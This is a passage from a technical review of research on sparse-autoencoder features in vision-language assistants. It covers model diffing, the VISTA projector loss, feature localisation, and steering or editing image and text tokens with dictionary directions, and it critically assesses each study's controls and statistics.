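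About 5 per cent of Llama Scope's features qualified as vision-preferring. A feature's "visual energy" measures how strongly it responds to the words of the prompt when there is also a picture. The researchers took both the features and the energy from the dictionary trained on text positions, and an appendix specifies that the energy covers only those positions. The terms "visual energy" and "vision-preferring" are therefore misleading, because they suggest that the features fire on image tokens.

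They chose text positions because a word that follows the picture can take in information from the image tokens through attention, so its activation may reflect both the question and the image. The text-position dictionary also stays close to the original, which makes it easier to compare individual features. This is a reasonable way to study how the language model uses a picture, but it leaves out the image tokens, where the dictionaries changed most.

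To narrow the set to spatial features, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for features that fired more often on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" than on ordinary VQAv2 questions. A feature could pass that test by responding to the word "left" alone, so they replaced the questions with neutral requests and kept only features that still fired. Their example of a neutral request, "Describe the positions of objects in the image," names no direction but is still about space, so a feature for spatial language in general could respond to it without using the image.

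They also traced how image information reaches some of these features. They replaced the image tokens at the input with an average image token, then used gradients to estimate which attention heads carried the resulting change to the feature at the text positions. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of it. One head in layer 13 was involved in several spatial relations, and on questions about objects "on top of" others it attended to the relevant parts of the image. The method is approximate, but the results support the idea that attention copies spatial information from the image tokens to the text positions.

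GPT-4o-mini also proposed a new description for each adapted feature after seeing up to five of the image-question pairs that activated it most strongly. It described one feature at layer 16 as responding to which way things face. A separate test of whether the original Llama Scope labels fit the same examples would be more relevant to anyone hoping to reuse text labels on images.

### Extending the method to three assistants

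In August 2026, much of the same group published *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), which generalizes the procedure into a method called MMDiff. The paper keeps the LLaVA-MORE results and adds PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, which is built on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. As before, the researchers took dictionaries from text-only suites, trained them on 50,000 VQAv2 pairs, and selected features from the versions trained on text positions.

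| Assistant | Original dictionaries | Features, all layers | Adapted share | Spatial features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama Scope, Top-K | 1.05 million | about 5% | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | 0.43 million | about 20% | about 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen-Scope, Top-K | 0.92 million | about 13% | about 2,800 (estimate) |

PaliGemma 2's adapted share is four times LLaVA-MORE's, but this does not mean that image training changed it four times as much. A feature counts as adapted only if its cosine is in the lowest quarter, so the share can never exceed 25 per cent, even if every feature in the dictionary has rotated by 90 degrees. A model that had barely changed would not necessarily have a low share either, since some features are always in the lowest quarter.

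In LLaVA-MORE, about a fifth of the features in that quarter are also active on the text positions, compared with half in InternVL3.5 and four fifths in PaliGemma 2. That share depends on the type of dictionary, the scale of its activations and the energy cutoff, as well as on the training. The original study used a cutoff of about 0.001 for LLaVA-MORE, while Batra and colleagues give 0.01 for PaliGemma 2.

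#### Do features keep their identity?

Features could have swapped places during the further training, which would make comparing them by number meaningless. If feature 500 had become a copy of the old feature 900, for example, its low cosine with the old feature 500 would not be evidence of a change in meaning. Batra and colleagues therefore searched the whole original Gemma Scope dictionary at each layer for the closest match to each adapted PaliGemma 2 feature. They classed 96.41 per cent of the features as preserved, 3.36 per cent as rotated in place and 0.23 per cent as new. None had moved to another feature's position.

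This settles the narrow question of numbering, but it appears to conflict with the adapted share. The adapted set contains about 85,000 PaliGemma 2 features, while only about 15,300 count as rotated or new in the matching test, so at least four fifths of the adapted features also count as preserved. This overlap is possible because the cutoff for the lowest quarter was a cosine of 0.881, which means a feature could count as adapted after turning only 28 degrees.

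Some of that rotation is noise from training. Batra and colleagues retrained the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries at eight layers with a different random seed and data order. The average cosine between matching features in the two runs was 0.93, and about 16 per cent of the features had a cosine below 0.9. Retraining on the same model can therefore move many features by amounts close to the selection cutoff. The paper's ten highlighted spatial features were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98, so their rotations are better evidence of adaptation than membership in the adapted set is in general.

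A feature's meaning can change even when its decoder direction is stable. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and further training can change the encoder while barely changing the decoder. One could check for this by running the original and adapted dictionaries on the same ordinary text and comparing the passages that activate each feature.

#### How much depends on the picture?

Batra and colleagues acknowledge that visual energy cannot distinguish a response to the image from a response to the words. They tested the difference in PaliGemma 2 by keeping the text fixed and changing the picture. The table gives the resulting change in the selected features' average strength:

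| Features selected for | A different photograph | A blank grey image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

They correctly conclude that these features depend on the image as well as the prompt. But the spatial features kept more than 90 per cent of their strength when the image was blank, so they respond mainly to the prompt. The text-reading features depend considerably more on the image, though they still kept over 60 per cent.

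Batra and colleagues point out that the different photograph is a weaker test than the blank image because it may contain some of the same things. Two street scenes, for example, are both likely to have objects beside one another. An effect that is small on average can still be important. A feature might always respond strongly to the word "left" and change only a little depending on whether the object is on the left, but that small change could decide the answer.

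Batra and colleagues also improved the neutral prompts, and about 60 per cent of the spatial candidates they tested kept firing on them. The new prompts avoid words such as "left" and "above", but one is still about the "relative positioning of objects". The prompts for the unsafe and text-reading features are ordinary requests to describe the image, which is a cleaner test.

### Changed weights or new data?

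A feature might rotate because visual instruction tuning changed it or because the two dictionaries were trained on different text, though both Oxford studies describe rotated features as changed by tuning. The original dictionaries learned from a base language model processing general text, while the adapted ones learned from a tuned assistant processing short questions about photographs. A feature for the word "left", for example, might rotate because tuning changed how the model represents the word, or because the word nearly always refers to a position in VQAv2 and often refers to politics or departures elsewhere.

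The missing control is to train the original dictionary further on the original language model, using the same VQAv2 text without the pictures. Any rotation in this control must come from the new data, the training settings or noise. Subtracting it from the rotation in the assistant would give better evidence of the effect of tuning, although some of the remaining rotation would still come from the pictures. Batra and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a later experiment, in which they remove selected directions from PaliGemma 2 at two stages of its training.

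The choice of text positions also favours the conclusion that tuning makes only limited changes. Batra and colleagues say their method needs dictionaries that stay close to the original, so they set aside those trained on image tokens because their features had moved too far in the early layers. They note that an adapted share of about 5 per cent in LLaVA-MORE agrees with earlier findings that dictionaries mostly transfer. That agreement is weak evidence, because they chose the positions where the dictionaries changed least and capped the share in advance.

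SAE-V better isolates the effect of the weights, since nothing else differs between its first two dictionaries, but it measures performance at only one layer and its text-trained dictionaries may be poor. Tuning probably leaves most text features usable on text, given SAE-V's result and the small rotations on text positions in LLaVA-MORE. Neither result shows whether tuning the language model brings image tokens closer to those features.

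To test this directly, a researcher could take an assistant trained with LLaVA's two-stage recipe and run the unchanged text-trained dictionary on its image tokens after each stage. They could then connect the final projector to the original language model and run the dictionary again. If the dictionary fits the image tokens much better in the tuned language model than in the original with the same projector, tuning the language model is responsible for the difference. If it fits equally well in both, any improvement since the caption stage must come from the projector.

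## Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Ordinary training does not require image tokens to resemble text. Kravets and colleagues added that requirement in a method called VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), which trains the projector to produce image tokens that lead to the right answer and that a text-trained dictionary can reconstruct. These tokens fit the dictionaries starting at the first layer, even in Llama 3.1 8B, where an ordinary projector's tokens did not fit at any layer.

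### Adding the dictionary's error to the loss

The vision encoder, the language model and the dictionaries all stay fixed, so training changes only the projector matrix. At each layer in a chosen set $M$, that layer's dictionary reconstructs the image tokens, and VISTA averages the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\|\hat{x}^{(l)} - x^{(l)}\|_2^2$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ stands for the image tokens at layer $l$ and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ for their reconstruction. VISTA adds this to the usual loss on the words of the answer:

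$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \mathcal{L}_{SAE}$$

The gradient passes back through the dictionaries and the early layers to the projector. As long as the same set $A$ of features stays active, the gradient for a single token is

$$\nabla_x \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 = 2\,(I - W_{dec}^{A}W_{enc}^{A})^{\top}(x - \hat{x})$$

so each step reduces the part of the token that the dictionary misses. Neither the number of active features nor their labels appear anywhere in this formula. As far as the dictionary loss is concerned, a patch of dog fur could be a perfect sum of features for contract law. Only the answer loss gives the projector a reason to choose features that have something to do with dogs.

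The two losses have no coefficient to balance them, so their relative weight depends on the size of the activations. The same formula may therefore constrain one language model much more tightly than another.

A projector can also reduce the dictionary loss just by shortening its output vectors. Without published lengths for these vectors, it is unclear how much of VISTA's improvement comes from shorter vectors and how much from better directions.

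The training data are the caption pairs and instruction examples that Venhoff and colleagues used. A full run takes about 200 hours on A100 processors for the smaller language model and 290 for the larger ones. With Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries for five layers add about 380 million fixed weights to the run, a modest addition given that it avoids having to train or label a new dictionary.

### Why the first five layers?

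Kravets and colleagues chose the layers by experimenting with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B. For each set of layers, they compared the label match rate, averaged over the whole network, with an average of four benchmark scores:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\text{MME total}}{28} + \text{GQA} + \text{POPE F1} + \text{LLaVA-Bench}\right)$$

Dividing by 28 converts the MME total, which has a maximum of 2,800, to a percentage.

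Constraining more layers raised the match rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 gave a slightly lower rate than the best setting, mainly because the rate dropped in the last layers. Training penalised reconstruction error in those layers, yet their labels matched the pictures less often, so lower error does not guarantee better labels.

The first five layers gave a good match rate and the benchmark average closest to that of an ordinary projector. Kravets and colleagues then used five layers for every other combination, calling this a heuristic because a full search would have taken too much compute.

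The first five layers are worth comparing with five from the middle of the network. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that its image tokens skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5. The average benchmark score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3. If image tokens need so little from the early layers, making them resemble text in those layers may restrict them unnecessarily.

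### Fit and label matches

With the added loss, the image tokens in both Gemma models matched text in error and density from the first layer onward. In Llama, both measures also fell sharply, leaving the tokens sparse. Because the loss penalises error in the first five layers, low error there shows only that the optimisation worked.

The density is slightly better evidence because the loss does not include the number of active features, but shorter vectors would also reduce that number. The training objective also did not include the fit in later layers, but that fit is less surprising than it sounds because the residual stream carries the early representation forward.

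The label match rate is much more informative, because the labels played no part in training. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, it roughly tripled on average. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 0.63 for images like those in the training data, which implies about 0.2 for the ordinary projector. Llama reached rates similar to Gemma's. The projector could have satisfied the dictionary loss with irrelevant features, so the increase is good evidence that the two losses together make relevant ones more likely. Even so, in more than a third of cases, none of the top three labels fitted.

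Kravets and colleagues also tested 500 images from DomainNet, which includes sketches, clip art, paintings and infographics. Although the projector had learned mostly from photographs, the match rate fell only five percentage points, to 0.58. The reconstruction error was 6.49, compared with 6.92 for text. With 500 images, chance could move a match rate by two or three points, so the true drop may be smaller or larger than five.

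They conclude that the alignment is structural rather than an artefact of the training set. A linear projector with about two million weights could hardly have memorised more than a million training examples anyway. Much of the alignment probably comes from DINOv2, which, as they point out, already places a sketch of a dog near a photograph of one. They did not run the ordinary projector on DomainNet, so we don't know whether VISTA's threefold advantage holds there.

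VISTA shows that a projector can be trained to fit the dictionaries, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary projectors fit them. Replacing LLaVA-1.5's projector with one trained as in VISTA would create a different assistant, and the labels would describe how that assistant represents images, not how LLaVA-1.5 does.

### Do the features fire in the right place?

A feature labelled "cat" is more useful if it fires on the patches that show the cat. To test whether features fire in the right place, Kravets and colleagues took 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset with a box drawn around each object. At every layer, they found the three most active features in the image and recorded which token activated each one most strongly. A judge model discarded features whose labels did not name an object in the photograph. Spatial localisation accuracy is the share of the remaining features whose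 token lay inside the box of the object named by the label.

| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

The chance that a random token lands in the box equals the box's share of the image, but Kravets and colleagues do not report the average share. DINOv2's scores are too high for this to matter much, but a score of 0.201 might be no better than chance. The scores also cover only features that had already passed the label test, so an encoder could score well even if few of its features matched anything.

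Kravets and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the encoders. CLIP learned to match whole images with captions, which does little to make it keep information about an object in the patches that show it. DINOv2's training also involved parts of images. DINOv2's scores barely change between language models, which supports this explanation. *ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, provides some independent support. Across 60 dictionaries trained directly on the outputs of five vision encoders, the choice of encoder accounted for most of the variation in quality.

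The encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because the three runs with CLIP used the same encoder and their scores ranged from 0.201 to 0.642. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the size of the language model plays a part. But Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as large as Gemma 2 9B, and it scored close to the much smaller Gemma.

A linear projector handles each patch separately, so it cannot move information from one patch to another, but it can amplify some of the information in a patch's CLIP vector more than the rest. If the vector contains information about both its own patch and the whole scene, one projector might amplify the patch information and another the scene information.

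In *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show how much the projector's training can matter. They trained LLaVA-1.5's projector with an extra loss that moves the image tokens covering an object towards the word embedding of its name. They then used that embedding to select the object's patches, and measured how well the selection overlapped with the object's true outline. The overlap was 0.065 for a random projector, 0.142 for LLaVA's own and 0.279 for theirs. They used the same encoder throughout and measured the overlap at the language model's input, before its layers could mix information between tokens.

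In VISTA's test, the language model's attention may also have moved information between patches, since the score combines all layers. One could check this from the token order, because image tokens usually enter row by row and each can attend only to those before it. If a "cat" feature fires on a patch above the cat, the language model cannot have carried the information there, so it must have come from the encoder. Misplaced features that appear only after the object would point to the language model. Reporting accuracy separately for each layer would also help.

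### Benchmark costs and gains

The table shows the benchmark scores with VISTA and, in brackets, the change from the ordinary projector. The last column averages the scores the same way Kravets and colleagues did to choose the layers.

| Language model | Encoder | MME perception | GQA | POPE accuracy | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 943 (−51) | 41.0 (−2.0) | 79.3 (−2.3) | −3.2 |
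| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 881 (−61) | 42.1 (−1.4) | 76.3 (−0.3) | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | I-JEPA | 719 (−188) | 39.2 (−1.3) | 73.6 (−0.5) | −5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 1,042 (−156) | 44.2 (−5.5) | 76.4 (−6.7) | −4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 1,086 (−85) | 47.3 (−0.2) | 83.2 (−0.6) | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | I-JEPA | 1,032 (−31) | 42.4 (−2.4) | 77.8 (−0.9) | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 1,062 (+66) | 44.5 (+3.2) | 79.2 (+3.0) | +3.3 |
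| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 1,175 (+160) | 51.6 (+10.6) | 84.2 (+7.5) | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | I-JEPA | 972 (+88) | 44.5 (+4.8) | 77.7 (+2.1) | +4.4 |

The Gemma models mostly became slightly worse, while Llama improved with every encoder. With DINOv2, Gemma's average loss was negligible because better LLaVA-Bench scores offset a fall in the MME total. The layers were chosen to keep the average up for DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, which partly explains the small loss there, so the equally small loss with Gemma 2 9B is more convincing.

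Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint uses up the limited capacity of smaller models. The CLIP results fit this explanation poorly, because Gemma 2 9B lost more than Gemma 2 2B.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two yes-or-no questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Each subtask's score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so guessing earns about 75 points per subtask, or about 750 on the ten perception subtasks and 300 on the four cognition subtasks. With VISTA, the I-JEPA version of Gemma 2 2B scored below the guessing level on perception. On cognition, 15 of the 18 assistants, with or without VISTA, scored below 300, so small changes in cognition scores mean very little.

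The gains in Llama are too large and consistent to dismiss, but they do not show that text-like features help it answer questions. VISTA's loss may have helped only by discouraging long vectors, since Li, Xue and colleagues had raised a smaller Llama assistant's scores just by normalising its image tokens.

Training Llama with normalised image tokens and no dictionary loss, or with a dictionary of random feature directions, would test this explanation. If either run produced the same gains, the particular features learned from text would not be the cause. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how many of the smaller changes in the table are noise.

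### Visual detail without a text feature

The dictionary loss penalises everything that the dictionary cannot reconstruct, whether or not it is useful. Suppose one component of a patch vector encodes the exact angle of a clock hand, and no text feature represents that angle. Preserving the component raises the dictionary loss, so training favours keeping it only if the training answers depend on it. The projector is therefore most likely to lose details that have no text feature and rarely affect the training answers.

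Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features, and they expect larger dictionaries to help. Larger dictionaries would improve the labels but may not help with details that people seldom put into words.

A linear projector need not destroy information, because it maps CLIP's or DINOv2's 1,024 dimensions to at least 2,304, and such a map is normally reversible. But it can shrink a component so much that the language model hardly responds to it. Some detail may also remain in the part of the image tokens that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, since VISTA's image tokens had about as much reconstruction error as text. The assistant could still use that detail, but nobody would find it by reading the labels of the dictionary's features.

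The published benchmarks give mixed evidence. MME's perception tasks include recognising celebrities, film posters, landmarks and artworks, and a dictionary of 16,384 features may be too coarse for these. Perception scores fell in all six Gemma assistants, as expected if VISTA had removed the details these tasks require, but rose in all three Llama assistants. Scores for the separate tasks would be more useful than the totals.

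POPE shows a similar split. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, the assistant correctly confirmed 62.4 per cent of the objects present, down from 74.5 per cent, but 94.2 per cent of its "yes" answers were correct, up from 86.8 per cent. With DINOv2, both changes went the other way. The assistants may have become more or less willing to answer "yes" without any change in the information available to them.

Ordinary projectors also change visual information, so VISTA needs to be compared with them rather than with a perfect copy. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection in three assistants. In LLaVA, roughly half the neighbours changed. When the vectors were used to search for photographs of the same bird species, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five fell from 21.8 per cent before projection to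 17.2 per cent after it. In Qwen2.5-VL, about 90 per cent of the neighbours changed but the search results improved, so a change of neighbours is not always harmful.

Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a network to recover the original patch vectors from the projected ones. LLaVA's answers tended to be worse when the patches needed for the answer were harder to recover. The correlation does not prove that the projector caused the mistakes, and the recovery network may have failed on some patches, as they acknowledge.

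Explicit alignment with language can make some visual information harder to use. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna through a shared sparse representation trained on images and captions. After this adaptation, the visual features supported simple judgements less accurately. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 65.5 per cent on spatial relations and from 66.6 to 59.8 per cent on object recognition. Their method differs from VISTA, and they did not run the same tests on an ordinary projector, so the size of the loss may not carry over.

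They then fed the original visual features back in alongside the adapted ones. The share of captions mentioning an object that was not in the picture was 9.1 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for a version that left the original features out of this step. The same remedy might restore lost detail in VISTA, but the dictionary would again not describe the restored detail.

Compressing the visual information does not necessarily make answers worse. Jiang and colleagues found that their patch-level loss concentrated the image tokens' variation in fewer directions than ordinary training did. After the usual instruction tuning, their assistant was better at locating described objects, and its accuracy on one standard test rose from 56.2 to 66.0 per cent. It also did slightly better on GQA. They still warn that guiding a projector towards words may lose visual information, because language is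 so compact.

The recovery test from *Lost in Embeddings* could measure this loss directly. A researcher would scale the tokens from an ordinary projector and a VISTA projector with the same encoder to the same range, then train a separate recovery network on each set. The comparison should include questions about details that are hard to name, such as the angle of a clock hand or the exact shape of a stain, because most questions in GQA and POPE are about things that have common names.

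## Changing answers with directions learned from text

An image token can activate a feature for cats even if no later layer uses that feature, in which case removing it would not change the assistant's answer. Reconstruction errors and label matches don't show whether the model uses a feature, so some researchers change the model's activations along the feature's direction and check whether the answer changes.

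Even on text, features that respond to a concept often have little influence on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features per layer from the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the words that its decoder direction promotes. They measured how well these words matched the ones that activated the feature, and how much more likely the listed words became after a neutral prompt when the feature was amplified. Few features scored highly on both measures. In the first half of the network, features tended to respond to particular words but had almost no effect on the output, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

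Features that mainly detect inputs could still be useful for editing image tokens in early layers. Arad and colleagues looked for features that make the model produce a word, whereas editing part of a picture means changing the information that later layers receive from the tokens for that part.

### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

All the edits use a feature's decoder direction $v$, here scaled to length 1. A researcher can add it to an image token $x$, subtract it, or project it out:

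$$x' = x + \alpha v, \qquad x' = x - \beta v, \qquad x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose the token's component along the "cat" direction, $x \cdot v$, is 6. Adding the direction at strength 10 raises the component to 16, and subtracting it at the same strength lowers it to −4. Projecting the direction out sets the component to 0, whatever it was before. Subtraction is cruder because it can leave some of the component behind or push it to negative values that the model has rarely encountered.

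These edits don't require the dictionary's encoder or its reconstruction, so they may work even on image tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly. But the right strength for adding or subtracting a direction depends on the length of the token's vector, because an edit of size 10 rotates a vector of length 1,000 by less than 1 degree.

Projection has worked on image tokens with directions that do not come from a dictionary. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) projected the text embeddings of object names out of LLaVA's image tokens, but only where the component was positive. Removing objects LLaVA had invented reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 51.1 to 35.5 per cent. Objects that were in the picture were harder to remove.

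### Editing patches with VISTA

Kravets and colleagues tested dictionary directions on image tokens most directly, using the projectors they had trained with the dictionary loss. They used 100 COCO photographs in which the target object filled 2 to 30 per cent of the image. They edited only the patches inside the object's box, with a strength of 10, in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

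One photograph showed a cat on a couch. After Kravets and colleagues replaced "cat" with "dog" in the cat's patches, the assistant described a white and tan dog on a couch with a pillow. When they only removed "cat", it described a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf. They suggest that removing a concept leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible.

For the full test, a judge model compared each new description with the original description and the photograph. A removal scored 0 if the object was still in the description, and a replacement scored 0 if the new object was missing or the original remained. A successful edit scored 2, or 1 if the description also added details not in the photograph. The table shows the average score with VISTA and, in brackets, with the ordinary projector.

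| Language model | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 1.43 (0.22) | 1.46 (0.06) |
| Gemma 2 2B | I-JEPA | 0.41 (0.34) | 0.81 (0.49) |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 0.40 (0.46) | 0.18 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 1.46 (0.22) | 1.49 (0.04) |
| Gemma 2 9B | I-JEPA | 0.43 (0.27) | 0.91 (0.13) |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.62 (0.03) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 1.29 (0.00) | 1.56 (0.02) |
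| Llama 3.1 8B | I-JEPA | 0.73 (0.10) | 1.08 (0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 0.08 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.02) |

With DINOv2, VISTA's edits usually worked in all three language models. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, they worked less often than with the ordinary projector even though VISTA's image tokens fit the dictionaries much better, so a good fit does not guarantee control over the answer.

The location of the information seems to matter more. Replacement scores rise with accuracy in VISTA's localisation test. They were 0.18 for CLIP with Gemma 2 2B and Llama, where accuracy was lowest, 0.62 for CLIP with Gemma 2 9B, between 0.81 and 1.08 for I-JEPA, and about 1.5 for DINOv2, where accuracy was highest. If the information about a cat is in tokens outside the cat's box, editing the patches inside the box will miss most of it. Editing the tokens on which the cat feature fires, wherever they are, would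 be a fairer test of CLIP. Editing every token changes too much. When Kravets and colleagues tried this with CLIP to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog, the assistant described a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

#### Why did the ordinary projector fail?

Kravets and colleagues take the gap between the two projectors as evidence that the dictionary loss makes text directions meaningful for image tokens. The length of the token vectors could explain part of the gap. The researchers used the same procedure for both projectors, and a strength of 10 would barely change the direction of the ordinary projector's token vectors if they were much longer.

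The failures fit this explanation. Krojer and colleagues had found that image tokens were longest with DINOv2 and that some of the most extreme lengths occurred in Llama 3. In this test, with the ordinary projector and Gemma 2 2B, replacement scored 0.06 for DINOv2, compared with 0.38 for CLIP and 0.49 for I-JEPA. Replacement almost never worked in Llama. Repeating the test with strengths proportional to each token's length would show how much of VISTA's advantage remains.

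#### Removal is weaker evidence than replacement

Almost any damage to the cat's patches could stop the assistant from mentioning a cat, but damage alone would be unlikely to make it mention a dog. The scoring also favours vague answers, since a description that omits the cat and adds nothing new gets the full 2 points. Editing the same patches with random directions of the same strength would show how many removals result from damage alone, but Kravets and colleagues do not report this control.

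Random directions can disrupt an assistant. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) studied how well six multimodal models follow visual evidence. A random vector lowered average accuracy from 14.7 to 5.9 per cent, while a learned steering vector raised it to 37.7 per cent.

VISTA also compares less favourably with earlier methods than its headline gains of 35 per cent for removal and 47 per cent for replacement suggest. VisionSAE, the best earlier method for removal, edits CLIP's output using a dictionary trained on CLIP. It removed the object in 95 of 100 images, compared with 96 for VISTA with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B. VISTA scored higher because it invented fewer details, although it still invented some in 49 images. The two methods also used different encoders. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, VISTA scored well below the best earlier methods, which reached 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement.

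#### Editing the picture or the words

An edit could work by making the model more likely to say "dog" regardless of the picture. To check this with the cat photograph, Kravets and colleagues applied the same change, subtracting the "cat" direction and adding the "dog" direction, to the text tokens. The assistant described a dog running in a park when given no image, and a dog playing in the grass next to a cat when given the photograph. Its description kept the couch and the pillow only when they edited the image patches.

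The contrast is convincing for this photograph, but one example cannot show how often it holds. It would be better to run the same comparison on all 100 photographs, and to test photographs of two cats while changing only one cat's patches. An edit that merely promoted the word "dog" would not be expected to change the model's answer about only one of the cats.

### Steering tuned assistants

Directions learned from text can also change answers in tuned assistants whose projectors were not trained to fit a dictionary. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which PaliGemma 2 10B was shown a yellow-orange image and Gemma Scope's direction for red was added to the image tokens at layer 20. As the strength increased, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then, above about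 75, to red. When the direction for blue was added to a green image, the answer changed to teal and then to blue. The intermediate colours suggest that the model combined the added direction with the colour already in the image, since making the word "blue" more likely would probably not by itself produce "teal".

They then tried to make assistants more accurate on spatial relations and counting. For each concept, they wrote 20 sentences with a key word, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table", and ran them through the text-only model on which the assistant was built. From the activations they derived three kinds of direction:

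- The dictionary direction averages the decoder directions of the features most active on the key words, after a language model has discarded the irrelevant ones.
- The probe direction comes from a linear classifier that separates the key words from other words in the same sentences.
- The mean-shift direction is the average activation on the key words minus the average on the other words.

Gan and colleagues added each direction at one layer, to the image positions, the text positions or both. This table gives the change in accuracy on spatial relations, in percentage points:

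| Assistant | Unsteered accuracy | Positions | Dictionary | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | text | +6.0 | +1.3 | +7.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | image | +2.7 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | text | −0.7 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | image | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | text | +2.7 | +4.7 | +6.7 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | image | +4.7 | −0.7 | +3.3 |

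Gan and colleagues conclude that mean shift works best overall, but its lead on spatial relations comes from the text positions, where it gained 6.0 points on average and the dictionary gained 2.7. At the image positions, the dictionary gained more than mean shift (2.5 points against 1.8). Gains on counting were smaller, at most 3.3 points for any method at any position.

Each test had only 150 questions, so these differences rest on few answers. The largest gain, 7.3 points, amounts to 11 questions, and a gain of 2.7 points to four. Even if steering had corrected four answers and spoiled none, a result that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. The best evidence here that dictionary directions help at image positions is their 4.7-point gain on Idefics3's image tokens, a net seven questions. Idefics3's results are also easier to interpret, because its image tokens cannot attend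 to the text after them. In PaliGemma 2 they can, so editing the text tokens may also change the image tokens in later layers.

Gan and colleagues chose the layer and strength from 96 combinations, using questions separate from the test questions. This keeps the search from directly inflating the test scores, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the direction matters. A random direction tuned the same way would be a good control, especially because a direction for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved PaliGemma 2 3B's spatial accuracy. Strength also has to be judged relative to the length of the model's hidden states. For the dictionary and probe directions, they tried strengths of 10 to 60 in PaliGemma 2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose hidden states are much smaller.

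#### Larger gains on other datasets

The same layers and strengths worked better on five other sets of questions. Mean shift gained 7.6 points on average, dictionary directions 6.0 and the best prompt 1.0. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, dictionary directions raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8 to 88.0 per cent, and mean shift raised it to 94.0. Gains that large are not due to chance. But Gan and colleagues picked the positions separately for each dataset, using 25 to 50 of its questions. The results also do not show how much the image tokens contributed.

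Steering may also have corrected a problem with how Idefics3 handled the task, since a general direction for number words contains no information about how many objects are in an image. Before steering, Idefics3 scored 66.5 per cent on Super-CLEVR, higher than its score on CLEVR, even though Super-CLEVR is harder.

The method may also understate how well the dictionaries steer, at least at text positions. Gan and colleagues chose features by the words that activate them. Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by their effect on the output raised a steering score for Gemma 2 9B Instruct from 0.293 to 0.546, above the 0.322 reported for a mean-difference direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also found that dictionaries steer text models much better than earlier work suggested.

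#### Separate regions, similar directions

A direction learned from text can work on image tokens even though those tokens look nothing like text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, which studies models that generate both words and pictures. In the middle layers of one such model, UniAR, images and sentences occupy separate regions. The gap between happy images and happy sentences was over ten times the gap between happy and sad images. Yet the direction from sad to happy was fairly similar in images and text, with a cosine of 0.47.

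On average, directions derived from text had 84 per cent as much effect on UniAR's images as directions derived from images. If LLaVA-style assistants have a similar geometry, individual directions from a text-trained dictionary could have sensible effects even if the dictionary reconstructs image tokens badly. However, Zeng and colleagues edited image tokens that the model was generating, whereas LLaVA's image tokens come from a vision encoder.

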